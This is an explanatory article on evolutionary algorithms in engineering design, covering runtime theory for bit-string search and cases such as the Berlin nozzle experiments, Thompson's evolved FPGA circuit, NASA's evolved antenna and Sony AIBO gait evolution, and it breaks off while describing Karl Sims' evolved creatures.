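# Evolutionary algorithms in engineering design, and whether they could produce higher intelligence

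## How an evolutionary algorithm works

Evolutionary algorithms are search methods that imitate natural selection. They make random changes to a set of candidate designs, score the results, and build the next set from the better ones. Engineers have used them to design antennas, electronic circuits, robot gaits and computer programs. Natural selection also produced the human brain, which raises the question of whether an evolutionary algorithm could turn a model with roughly the abilities of an animal into something more intelligent in a reasonable time.

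The procedure itself is short.

1. Choose an encoding. The algorithm never handles an antenna or a brain directly. It handles a genome, which is just data (a string of bits, a list of numbers, a piece of code), and the encoding is the rule that turns the genome into the thing itself.
2. Create a population, meaning a set of genomes, usually at random.
3. Score it. Build or simulate the design that each genome describes and measure how well it does the job. The resulting number is the fitness score, and selection uses nothing else.
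4. Select. Keep the better-scoring genomes as parents and drop the rest.
5. Vary. Copy the parents with small random changes (mutation), or mix the genomes of two parents (crossover), or do both.
6. Go back to step 3 with the new population. Each round is one generation. Stop when the score is good enough or the budget runs out.

The algorithm generates variants at random, but the plain version above does not use chance to choose among them. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, compare selection to animal breeding and complain that early opponents heard the word "mutation" and assumed the whole method was random trials.

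### One generation by hand

Take genomes of eight bits, and let the fitness score be the number of ones. (No engineer needs a computer to find the best string here, which is what makes it a good test.) Four random strings might look like this:

| String | Genome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11100100 | 4 |
| B | 01001111 | 5 |
| C | 00100010 | 2 |
| D | 10010001 | 3 |

The mean score is 3.5. Selection keeps A and B. Crossover cuts both after the third bit and swaps the tails. Joining 111 from A to 01111 from B makes 11101111, which scores 7. The remaining pieces make 01000100, which scores 2. The children have nine 1s between them, the same as the parents, but seven are now in one string.

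Mutation then gives each bit in the children a small chance of flipping, say one in eight. Suppose the first child doesn't change, but the first bit of the second child flips, making it 11000100, which scores 3. If the parents stay in the population with their children, the four scores are 4, 5, 7 and 3. The mean has risen to 4.75, and the best score has risen from 5 to 7.

The best string now lacks only a one in the fourth place. Crossover cannot supply it because all four strings have a zero there, so it can only come from mutation. The only string that had a one in that place was D, which selection dropped for its low total.

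### A hundred bits

There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, or about 10^30, so finding the string of all ones by random guessing takes about 10^30 tries on average.

The simplest evolutionary algorithm, which theorists call the (1+1) EA, has one parent, one child and no crossover. It starts with a random string of n bits and copies it, flipping each bit with probability 1/n. If the copy scores at least as well as the parent, it becomes the new parent. Otherwise the parent stays. Either way, the algorithm then makes another copy.

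To estimate the expected number of trials, suppose s of the n bits are still wrong. A trial can make progress by flipping one wrong bit and leaving the rest unchanged. For any particular wrong bit, the chance of this is (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. Each trial therefore has a chance of at least s/(e·n) of making progress. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) bases its proof for this algorithm on this bound. The bound means the next improvement takes at most e·n/s trials on average. Adding up these averages for s = n down to 1 gives e·n·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), and the sum in brackets grows like the natural logarithm of n. The total is on the order of e·n·ln n, which is about 1,250 trials for 100 bits.

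That figure is close to the true value, not just an upper bound. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) cites upper and lower bounds that agree on it for long strings. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Carvalho Pinto and a different Doerr, 2018) quotes a finer formula, e·n·ln n − 1.89n plus some small terms, which lowers the estimate for 100 bits to about 1,070 trials. Progress slows greatly as fewer wrong bits remain. With 50 bits wrong, about one trial in four brings an improvement, but correcting the last bit takes about 270 trials.

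So the evolutionary search needs about a thousand trials where the guesser needs 10^30. When the search finds a string with 70 ones, it keeps that string and looks for a change that brings the count to 71. The guesser may well hit a string with 70 ones at some point too, but doesn't use it to make the next guess.

According to *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017), counting ones is the easiest problem for this algorithm among those with a single best answer, so the figure of a thousand can't be assumed to hold for other problems.

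### The same search with a different score

Suppose the algorithm and the target stay the same, but the score is now 1 for the string of all ones and 0 for every other string. Until the target is found, every mutant ties with its parent and replaces it, so the string changes at random. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) treats this case as equivalent to running the algorithm with no selection. Doerr gives the expected time as about 1.58 × 2^n trials, or 2 × 10^30 for 100 bits, which is somewhat worse than guessing. It is worse because about 37% of the mutants are exact copies of the parent. Only about 63% of trials test a string different from the parent, which multiplies the expected time by 1/0.63, or about 1.58.

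Theorists have worked out other scores for the same target. The first two figures in the table below follow from results in Carvalho Pinto and Doerr, and the others follow from results that Doerr collects.

| What earns a high score | Trials to find 100 ones |
|---|---|
| Number of ones | about 1,070 |
| Number of ones before the first zero | about 8,600 |
| Number of ones, but with a dip near the top that takes five simultaneous flips to cross | on the order of 10^10 |
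| Only the perfect string | about 2 × 10^30 |
| Number of zeros, except that the perfect string beats everything | on the order of 10^200 |

In the last row, each step that selection favors leads away from the answer, so the search does far worse than random guessing.

The rows of the table differ in their fitness landscape, which is the way the fitness score changes as the genome changes. Each genome can be thought of as a place on a map, with its score as the height of the ground. A smooth landscape has slopes, so a small change to the genome makes a small change to the score, and a series of small improvements leads to a good solution. A broken landscape has flat plains, gaps, or slopes that lead only to a low peak. Evolutionary algorithms do better than guessing only because of the slopes. Anyone who wants to evolve intelligence has to ask which row of the table that task resembles, and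 knowing that evolution has produced intelligence once is not enough to answer this.

### Planks and nozzles

The field developed in several places at once, and its branches differ mainly in what they use as a genome. Genetic algorithms, which go back to John Holland's work in Ann Arbor in the 1960s, store designs as strings of symbols and usually recombine them. Evolution strategies, which come from Berlin, add random noise to lists of numbers and move toward the variants that score well. Genetic programming evolves computer programs, so a mutation may rewrite an instruction and a crossover may swap whole blocks of code.

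Evolution strategies began without a computer. In 1964 Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, students at the Technical University of Berlin with access to a wind tunnel, wanted a procedure that could find low-drag shapes by experiment alone. They first tried it on six flat planks joined in a row by five adjustable hinges, because they already knew that the shape with the least drag was a flat plate. Each hinge had 51 positions, so there were 51^5, or 345,025,251, possible shapes. Testing them all at one measurement a minute would take more than 650 years.

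The textbook methods, adjusting one hinge at a time or estimating the steepest direction from small test moves, left the planks stuck in an S-shaped fold. Rechenberg's alternative, as Beyer and Schwefel record it, was to change all the variables at once, at random and mostly by small amounts, then keep the result if it was no worse and otherwise go back. This is the one-parent search with hinges in place of bits. For random numbers, the students tossed children's playing chips with a plus on one side and a minus on the other. Two pluses moved a hinge one way, two minuses moved it the other way, and a mixed pair left it alone.

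It worked, though *Evolutionary Computation Classics* (2006), a history of these experiments, reports that the final plate was only nearly flat. The drag measurements were too coarse to distinguish a flat plate from a nearly flat one, and selection cannot favor the better of two designs when both get the same score.

Schwefel, by then at the electrical company AEG, next took on a real design problem, finding the best internal shape for a nozzle in which hot water flashes into steam. Nobody had a simulation of that flow, so he had to test each design in metal and score it by its thrust. TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES* describes the encoding. Each nozzle was built from conical segments, and its genome listed the number of segments before and after the throat, the narrowest point, along with the inside diameter at every 10 mm. The inlet stayed at 32 mm and the throat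 at 6 mm. Mutation changed the other diameters in steps of 2 mm and could also delete or duplicate a segment. A duplicated segment started with the same diameter as the original, so even a change in length altered the shape fairly gently.

The run took about 200 generations and found 45 improvements, so more than three in four trials failed. Blind variation had produced a strange-looking winning shape, and Bartz-Beielstein, Preuss and Reinholz note in *Evolutionary Algorithms For Optimization Practitioners* that engineers understood it only after further investigation. According to lecture slides from TU Dortmund, the gain was 25%. Beyer and Schwefel still called it the best shape known in 2002, though the nozzle was Schwefel's own work.

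In his 1965 thesis, Schwefel ran the method on a computer, on a landscape shaped like a curved ridge, and found that it could get stuck at points that were not even local peaks. All the nearest settings scored worse, and the larger jumps that would have helped were very unlikely, or impossible, under his mutation rule. To remedy this, he replaced the fixed steps with continuous random noise. Whether a landscape is smooth or broken therefore depends on the encoding and the mutation rule as well as the score, because they determine which designs count as neighbours.

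Rechenberg worked out the theory for two idealised landscapes in his 1971 dissertation. He found that the best step size is one at which roughly one mutation in five succeeds. The nozzle run, with 45 successes in 200, came close to that. He also found that progress per generation is inversely proportional to the number of variables, so doubling the variables halves the progress. A nozzle has a few dozen numbers in its genome and a large neural network has billions, which alone is a reason for caution about extrapolating from nozzle design to the evolution of brains.

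In *Case studies in evolutionary experimentation and computation*, Rechenberg (2000) called the general condition for success strong causality, meaning that similar causes must have similar effects, at least over stretches of the landscape. His example of a hopeless case was the search for a counterexample to Euler's conjecture that it takes at least k different kth powers to add up to another kth power. A counterexample would be a few whole numbers, which are easy to write as a genome, but Rechenberg could see no way to write a score that would lead step by step toward a counterexample.

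### Four questions to ask of any job

Rechenberg also called his method "the universally best of all optimization strategies". *The Basics of Evolution Strategies* (2024), an introduction for teachers, quotes that line but recommends a classical method for any problem with a mathematical form that such a method can handle. Whether evolution suits a task, such as designing a nozzle or producing a mind, depends on four questions.

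1. What may vary? The encoding fixes which designs the search can reach. Schwefel's nozzles all had a throat of 6 mm, so if a throat of 5 mm would have been better, no run of any length could have found it.

2. What earns a high score? The score has to rise along the way and not only at the end. It does not have to be a formula. In one experiment that *The Basics of Evolution Strategies* describes, the task was to match the taste of a target coffee by blending five others. Each generation had five new blends, three professional tasters picked the closest, and after eleven generations they could not tell the chosen blend from the target. That is 55 blends in all.

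3. What does one trial cost? Carvalho Pinto and Doerr count trials because in typical applications they are the most expensive part of the search. A thousand trials take a fraction of a second when a trial means counting ones. If each trial takes two weeks and they run one after another, a thousand of them take 38 years.

4. Does a better search method exist? Mutation finds a good direction by trying directions at random. Sometimes a designer can calculate which small change to each parameter would improve the result, and then gradient descent, which makes exactly those changes, will usually get there in far fewer steps.

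## Designing a circuit or an antenna

Schwefel needed a new piece of metal for every nozzle he tested. Circuit designers can avoid that expense with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose wiring depends on bits in its memory. Loading different bits makes a different circuit, so an evolutionary algorithm can use the bits as the genome and test each circuit on the chip itself.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the first circuit evolved directly on an FPGA, which Adrian Thompson produced at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. Human designers keep FPGAs predictable by following rules about clocks and feedback, but Thompson imposed none of those rules. The resulting circuit did its job with very few parts, in a way nobody has fully explained.

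### Telling two tones apart

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a grid of 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of it. In this experiment each cell exchanged signals only with its four neighbours. It could compute any logic function of two inputs, and on each side it could send out either the result or a signal that had come in from another side. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so the genome had 1,800 bits. No setting of those bits could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any of them.

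The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is trivial for a circuit with a clock to count against, or with a resistor and capacitor to set a delay, but Thompson supplied neither. The cells respond within a few nanoseconds, while the two waves repeat every 1 ms and every 0.1 ms, about five orders of magnitude slower. "Many people thought this would not be possible," he writes.

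The search was an ordinary genetic algorithm that started with a population of 50 random strings. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with the top string averaging twice as many offspring as the middle one. Crossover happened with a probability of 0.7, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

To score a circuit, the computer reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in a random order that changed every time. An integrator, which adds up voltage over time, gave one reading per burst. Apart from a constant factor, the fitness score was

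| k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit scored well if its average output voltage differed greatly between the two tones. It didn't matter which tone gave the higher voltage, because Thompson reasoned that the more solutions there are, the easier they are to find.

The constants were k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. Thompson chose them by measurement so that a circuit that merely connects the input to the output would score zero. Such a circuit gives slightly different readings at the two frequencies, and with both constants set to 1, that small difference trapped the search at this useless design.

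An earlier scoring method had also failed. It checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and a logical 1, so a circuit got no credit for moving its voltage slightly in the right direction. With the integrator, these small improvements raised the score.

The output of the best circuit changed as follows.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
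| 0 | 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
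| 4,100 | No visible faults |

The first winning circuit could not tell the tones apart, and it scored above zero only because of noise. Later generations did not steadily refine one response. By generation 1,400, a messier response to the 1 kHz tone had replaced the neat one because it separated the tones better. Sometime before generation 2,800, the high and low outputs swapped, which did not lower the score under the formula.

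Thompson says the intermediate waveforms would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a high-gain amplifier that designers normally keep fully on or fully off. In this circuit the gates also operated between those two states, so a chip made for digital logic was working as an analog device.

The run lasted 5,000 generations, or 250,000 trials. At five seconds each, the trials would take about two weeks, which is consistent with the two to three weeks the experiment took. There are about 10^542 possible strings of 1,800 bits, so the run tested only a tiny fraction of them.

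The fifty genomes had become closely related before the score began to rise. According to traditional theory, a search should stall in that state. *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley's review of the field, reports that later analysis traced the progress to neutral networks, which are chains of neighbouring genomes with the same score. A population can drift along such a chain without lowering its score until it reaches a genome that one more mutation can improve. The all-or-nothing search for a hundred ones also drifts among genomes with equal scores, but only one genome scores higher, whereas Thompson's search evidently had improvements close by.

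### Cells that connect to nothing

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He ruled out about half of them by tracing every path that could reach the output. Next, a program picked a cell at random, froze its output at 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program undid the change. Otherwise it left the cell frozen and picked another. Some cells had too little influence for the program to detect individually, but freezing several of them together had an obvious effect. Thompson therefore checked those cells himself, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change.

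The working circuit consisted of 32 cells. Thompson found that freezing certain cells harmed the circuit, even though no path led from them to the output. The result computed by one of these cells went to no other cell, yet freezing it badly degraded the circuit. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

He and a Sussex colleague, Paul Layzell, later explained part of this. The circuit measures the length of each high pulse in the input. Its internal signals settle within about 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse and stay constant until the pulse ends, which takes half a millisecond for the slower tone. Yet the output is correct within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, so something on the chip must keep track of time while every signal that they could measure is constant. They guessed that a tiny unintended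 capacitance slowly charges or discharges, but neither a digital simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the effect. The mysterious cells turned out to be on or beside paths where exact delays mattered.

Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit takes up much less silicon than a human design for the same task would. He added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

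### One corner of one chip

A circuit that relies on such faint effects is also sensitive to its surroundings. The chip's case stayed within about five degrees of 31 °C during the run, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. At 43 °C, the output for the higher tone dropped to 0 volts for a small part of the time. At 23.5 °C, the output for the lower tone kept jumping to 5 volts. The circuit has no separate clock, so its timing depends on the speed of its components, which changes with temperature.

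The circuit's performance also depended on its location on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

For about two decades it was hard to check how general this was, because Xilinx discontinued the chip and manufacturers began to encrypt the configuration files of their FPGAs, so researchers no longer knew which bit did what. Engineers outside the field eventually decoded the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) used this chip to repeat another of Thompson's tasks, evolving an oscillator that runs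 at a set frequency.

The researchers scored each circuit as 1 divided by its error in hertz, so a circuit scored 0.001 if it was 1,000 Hz off, 0.25 if it was 4 Hz off, and 1 if it was 1 Hz off. As expected, the best score rose slowly to 25% of the maximum over 70 generations, then reached the maximum within five more. The winning oscillator's frequency still drifted by as much as 100 Hz when the researchers watched it for longer. They suspect several causes, including that a one-second test was too short to enforce stability.

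Whitley and colleagues then loaded the evolved oscillator onto three more chips of the same model. It did not work on two of them, and on the third it ran at around 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from the original. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output failed. They had also designed a simple oscillator by hand, and it ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6% of one another. This suggests that the chips were not very different, and that the evolved design was far more sensitive to their differences than the human one.

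Thompson sought more robust circuits by testing them under harsher conditions. According to Gordon and Bentley, he listed what could vary in practice: temperature, supply voltage, differences in manufacture and packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output, and position on the chip. He then let the old population evolve further on five FPGAs kept at the extremes of these conditions. Robust behaviour evolved in four of the five cases, although the test covered only a few of the conditions a circuit might meet.

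With Layzell, he also ran a version in which the circuits could use a 6 MHz clock signal but didn't have to. The winning circuit used the clock, and it behaved in an ordinary digital simulator exactly as it did on the chip, which the first circuit never had. Digital designs weren't required, but they tolerate changes of temperature and chip, and circuits with that tolerance now scored higher on the test.

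Another option is to accept that a circuit suits only one environment and evolve a new circuit when the environment changes. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes work on circuits that reconfigure themselves during operation, for missions where temperatures fall below −220 °C or exceed 470 °C. Most mutations do harm, though, so a device that evolves while in use has to try out many bad designs. Gordon and Bentley cite NASA researchers who ruled out critical spacecraft controls because nobody can validate the result in advance, and who worked on sensors instead.

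### The oscillator that was a radio

An evolved circuit can also depend on something in the test setup that the finished design will not have. Jon Bird and Layzell, again at Sussex, set out to evolve an oscillator from transistors, and one of the circuits produced a wave of the right frequency without oscillating. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the circuit had no internal feedback loop to generate the wave. It was acting as a radio receiver, picking up radiation from a nearby computer and passing it on to the oscilloscope.

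Layzell described his reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor". The score measured only the wave at the output, not its source, and this search could find a receiver more easily than an oscillator. Nobody had listed the computer among the available parts. An electronics engineer would have considered it background equipment, but the circuits were physically affected by everything in the room that radiated.

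Thompson's 32-cell circuit came from the same freedom. On real hardware, evolution can use any physical effect, including ones the designer would have excluded if anyone had thought of them.

### Growing a circuit in a simulator

Scoring designs in a simulator prevents nearby computers and faulty chips from affecting the results. John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming at Stanford, used this approach in the 1990s. In his method, each genome is a program tree, and running the program builds the circuit.

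The program starts with an embryo, a minimal circuit with a signal source, a load and at least one wire that the program can change. Some instructions turn a wire into a resistor, a capacitor or an inductor and set its value. Others split a component into two in series or in parallel, or connect a point to ground. Crossover between trees can put a piece of one circuit inside another. Because each instruction modifies a circuit that is already complete, the result rarely has unconnected ends. SPICE, a standard circuit simulator, then calculates the circuit's response.

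One of Koza's tasks was to design a low-pass filter that would pass frequencies below 1,000 Hz and block those above 2,000 Hz. The score added up the errors at 101 frequencies between 1 Hz and 100 kHz. His team used populations of several hundred thousand circuits on a parallel computer with 64 processors. A run of dozens of generations therefore took tens of millions of simulations, compared with 250,000 trials in Thompson's run.

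One evolved filter had the ladder layout that George Campbell of AT&T patented in 1917, which is the basis for the claim that the method matches patented inventions. Koza argues that a patent office once judged the design to be new and not obvious, so a machine that arrives at it without being shown it has done something that would count as inventive in a person. The argument has force, since nothing in the embryo or the score specifies a ladder. But the filter is weaker evidence about hard design problems, because filters of this kind have been in textbooks for generations, the simulator scores them reliably, and their response improves gradually as sections are added to the ladder.

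Some of the circuits that Koza evolved did not look like textbook designs. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) discusses one of them, a crossover filter, which sends low notes to one loudspeaker and high notes to another. An engineer would design two separate filters, but Koza's circuit had many connections between the two halves, because neither the encoding nor the score gave any reason to keep them apart.

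Designs evolved in simulation can perform worse when they are built, a problem called the simulation gap. Gordon and Bentley report that Koza's team evolved many circuits in SPICE that they could not build, because the simulator allows extremely high currents that real components cannot carry. Simulator errors like this are a common cause of bad search results. SPICE also held the temperature at exactly 27 °C, so the score did not reward circuits for working at other temperatures.

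Layzell adds that the writers of such software assume conventional uses of transistors, so its predictions are least reliable for the unconventional circuits that make evolution interesting. Of the nine kinds of evolved circuit he listed from the literature of the time, only two, both Thompson's, existed in hardware.

Circuits evolved in simulation can fail on a real chip, and the reverse also happens. Adrian Stoica's group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory evolved transistor circuits on real chips and found that some of them did not work in simulation. The group then scored some circuits in each generation on the chip and others in the simulator, so that a design had to succeed in both to last. Other researchers make reliability a separate goal of the search. *Evolutionary Synthesis of Failure-Resilient Analog Circuits* (2022), from the University of Ljubljana, describes a method that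 stores a circuit's connections as a triangular table and uses a genetic algorithm that can handle several scores at once.

### Why evolved digital circuits stay small

Thompson's circuit had one input and two tones to tell apart, so ten bursts of sound were a fair test. An arithmetic circuit has to be right for every combination of input bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of combinations. A circuit that multiplies two numbers takes both as input, so making each number one bit longer quadruples the number of combinations.

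| Size of each number | Input bits | Cases to check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 6 | 64 |
| 8 bits | 16 | 65,536 |
| 16 bits | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 32 bits | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |

Scoring one candidate once means testing all of these cases, and a run may need millions of candidates. Gordon and Bentley give the example of a circuit with 80 input pins. At a million cases a second, going through its truth table once would take about 38 billion years.

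Testing only a sample of the inputs has worked badly for exact arithmetic. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson (not Adrian Thompson) tried to evolve a three-bit multiplier from part of its 64-row table, but the resulting circuits did not get the remaining rows right. Drawing a new random sample every generation did not help either. Each row of a multiplier's table carries about the same amount of information, so a circuit can be right on the rows tested and wrong on the rest.

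Human designers avoid the problem because they work from a rule for multiplication instead of learning it from a table. They build a circuit that follows the rule and can prove that it is right for inputs nobody has tested. Miller's group hoped to find rules through evolution too. They evolved many one-bit and two-bit adders, compared them, and recognised the ripple adder, in which each stage passes a carry to the next. A person can extend that principle to any number of bits. The group had to recognise the principle themselves, but they later began work on software to find such patterns automatically.

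Within these limits, evolution has produced some very compact circuits. Miller's two-bit and three-bit multipliers, for example, were much smaller than conventional ones, partly because the search used kinds of gate that standard algebraic methods handle poorly.

Approximate circuits don't have to give exact answers every time. Miller and Thomson had more success with square roots than with multiplication, as long as the missing test cases affected only the least significant bits of the answer. Many applications can tolerate errors of that size. Lukáš Sekanina's group at Brno University of Technology starts from conventional eight-bit adders and multipliers and evolves versions that use less area and power but make small errors. Eight-bit arithmetic has only 65,536 cases, so a computer can measure each candidate's error exactly. Starting from a working design also shortens the search, compared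 with starting from random gates. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to propose mutations, also started from a working design when it simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips.

Better encodings address the other half of the difficulty, the size of the search space. A group at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory replaced single gates with larger ready-made functions. This shortens the genome, but someone has to choose functions that suit the problem. Thompson also objected that when the smallest possible change is large, the fitness landscape becomes rougher, and in the extreme case the search is no better than random guessing.

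Other encodings let the genome grow. Ricardo Zebulum started with short genomes that could lengthen during the run, and found that slow growth produced smaller working circuits than fast growth. Jim Torresen divided the test cases for a character-recognition task into groups by hand and evolved a separate circuit for each group, with promising results. This made the search easier but required a person to know how to divide the task.

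Most of the practical successes in Gordon and Bentley's review used small genomes within a structure designed largely by people. One system compressed black-and-white images for high-precision printers. Its designers fixed the compression method and used a genetic algorithm only to choose which neighbouring pixels would predict the next one. It beat the international standard for such images by about 50% on average. Another system adjusted the filters in mobile telephones after manufacture to correct for components slightly off specification. Dependence on the individual chip does no harm there, because the purpose is to tune that chip.

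### An antenna for three satellites

A bent-wire antenna is better suited to simulation than a chip full of transistors, because its behaviour depends almost entirely on its shape and physicists have good methods for calculating the radio waves around it. In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission with antennas that Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center had designed with an evolutionary algorithm.

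The antenna had to fit in a space roughly 15 cm wide and 15 cm high, transmit at 8,470 MHz, and receive at about 7,209 MHz. It also had to radiate well around the satellite, at angles between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis.

In the main version, the genome was a short program of drawing instructions. One instruction extended the wire by a given length at a given thickness, another changed the drawing direction, and the program could branch. The program drew a single arm, and the software added three copies at quarter turns to complete the antenna. A second version had no branches and stored the arm as a list of numbers.

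The Numerical Electromagnetics Code, a standard program for wire antennas, calculated how each design would perform. The score multiplied two kinds of penalty, and the lowest score won. One kind measured how much of the signal the antenna would reflect back into the transmitter or receiver cable. The other measured how far the radiation fell short in the required directions. Multiplying the penalties made it harder for a design to offset a poor result on one requirement with a good result on the other.

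The evolved antennas looked like bent paper clips. The team built a branching design and compared it with a quadrifilar helix, a conventional antenna of four spiral wires that a contractor had designed for the same mission. Each satellite needed two antennas, so the engineers mounted pairs on a full-size model and measured them in a chamber that absorbs reflections. Two conventional antennas radiated 38% of the power, one of each type radiated 80%, and two evolved antennas radiated 93%. The evolved design also needed no extra circuitry to match it to the radio. The team estimated that designing and building the first evolved prototype took three person-months, compared with five for the helix.

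Then NASA changed the launch plan to put the satellites in a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to work in directions within 40 degrees of its axis. The prize design could not do this, because every antenna that the encoding could describe had four identical arms at quarter turns, which cancel one another's signal along the axis.

The team saw the cause, dropped the symmetry and let the program draw a single arm. They also extended the score to cover the new directions. Within a month of the change, they had two new designs and working prototypes that performed acceptably against the new requirements. A single-arm antenna later flew. The 93% figure is for the earlier four-arm design, not the one that flew.

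Much of that speed came from the Ames team's ability to rerun an automatic process. The team changed a few lines of code and started the computers again, whereas a human designer would have had to rework the conventional antenna by hand. But the decisive change was to the encoding, and people made it because they understood why the old encoding could not work.

### Radio chips from Princeton

Each of those antenna trials needed a new calculation of the electromagnetic field. These calculations are slow enough to limit any search for the intricate metal patterns inside a high-frequency radio chip. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton reduced the computing time by training a neural network to predict the result. Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues described the method in *Nature Communications* in December 2024.

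Engineers normally choose a familiar shape for the metal parts of such a chip, such as a coil or a pair of coupled lines, and adjust its dimensions. The Princeton group divides the area into small squares, each with or without metal, so that almost any flat pattern is possible. The network learns from simulated examples how a pattern responds to signals of different frequencies. It can then estimate a new pattern's response almost at once, and the group can go from a specification to a design in minutes.

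The neural network is trained by gradient descent on those examples, so the central advance does not come from evolutionary methods. Testing a pattern with the network takes little computation, which would help any method of proposing patterns, including mutation and selection. But the network can be wrong about patterns unlike those it learned from, which creates a new kind of simulation gap. The group checks its designs with full simulations and by building chips. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand the resulting shapes, which look random, and that human designers still have to correct some of the mistakes.

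## Designing a walking robot

Unlike an antenna, a walking robot has to move, so its designer needs both a body and a controller to drive the motors, and each has to suit the other. It is easier to start with an existing body and search only for a gait.

### Sony's robot dog

In the late 1990s Sony was preparing to sell AIBO, a robot dog with three motors in each leg. Its engineers could program a crawl by hand, because a crawling robot is stable throughout its stride. They had much less success with dynamic gaits, in which momentum keeps the robot from falling. Their hand-programmed pace, a gait that swings both legs on one side together, sometimes moved the robot backward. They never got the robot to trot, a gait that swings diagonal pairs of legs together.

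*Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots* (Hornby, Takamura and colleagues, 2005) describes how the team evolved these gaits on the robot itself. The robot already had software that moved each foot around a repeating path and calculated the joint angles this required, so the search only had to improve how it stepped. Sixty-one numbers controlled the movement. For the first experiments, on a prototype of the dog, the team fixed some of these numbers and made others equal, which left a genome of 20. The genome determined the position and tilt of the body, the path and speed of the swinging legs, how much the body swayed, and how stiffly the motors held their positions during the stride.

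The trials took place in a walled pen with a strip of coloured cloth at each end. The robot turned until its camera was centred on a strip, measured the distance to it, ran toward it for seven seconds, and measured again. Each gait's score was the average speed multiplied by a measure of how straight the robot had run. If the robot fell, the gait scored zero, and the robot got up by itself and tried the next one.

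The same gait could score quite differently from one trial to the next, so the team averaged three trials, which took about two minutes. Even then, a bad distance reading sometimes gave a poor gait a high score and pulled the search toward it. To correct this, the team retested each gait after it had served as a parent four times.

The population started as 30 random gaits that did not make the robot fall over. For the pace, the team had to try 84 random gaits to find these 30. Each new gait was either a copy of a good one with one to eight numbers slightly changed or a mixture of two good ones, and it replaced a worse gait in the population.

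| Gait of the prototype | Origin | Speed (metres per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | By hand | 5 |
| Fast crawl | By hand | 6 |
| Trot | Evolved | 6.5 |
| Pace | Evolved | 10.2 |

Evolving the pace gait took 330 evaluations, or about 11 hours at two minutes each. It then stopped improving because of a flaw in the test. The robot often turned slightly while switching to a new gait, so it lost points for straightness even if it then ran straight. By then, differences in score between the best gaits were mostly due to luck, so selection could do little to improve them.

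These gaits had the same weakness as Thompson's tone circuit. They often performed quite differently on another robot of the same model, or on another floor. Like Thompson, the team responded by making the test harder. For the version of AIBO that Sony was going to sell, they laid six plastic rods across the carpet, so that a robot would trip if it dragged its feet. They did three runs with the rods and three without, each of 500 evaluations and about 25 hours. Then they tried the best gait from each kind of run on four surfaces, using three robots. The gait evolved with the rods was faster on all four surfaces.

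A further run, starting from one of the better gaits, produced a trot of 9 metres per minute. Sony's quality assurance department approved the trot, and Sony used it on the AIBO it sold to the public. Hornby and colleagues say the company sold more than 10,000 of that model.

This was a favourable case for evolution because the genome was short, small gains in speed usually raised the score, and people had used their experience with hand-made gaits to choose sensible ranges for the starting values.

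### Evolving the body as well

In 1994, Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved simulated creatures made of rigid blocks. The genome specified both the arrangement of the blocks and the network that controlled them.

The genome was a directed graph, which is a set of nodes connected by arrows. Each node described a block, including its dimensions, the type of joint that attached it to its parent, and how far that joint could bend. Each arrow specified where to attach the next block, at what angle and scale, and whether to mirror it. To build a creature, the program started at one node and followed the arrows, adding a block at each step. Two arrows from a body node to the same leg node made two legs. An arrow from a node back to itself made a chain of similar segments, such as a tail, and a number in the node limited the repetitions.

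This encoding lets a small genome describe a body with many parts. One mutation can lengthen every leg that comes from the same node, whereas a genome that listed the legs separately would need a matching mutation for each.

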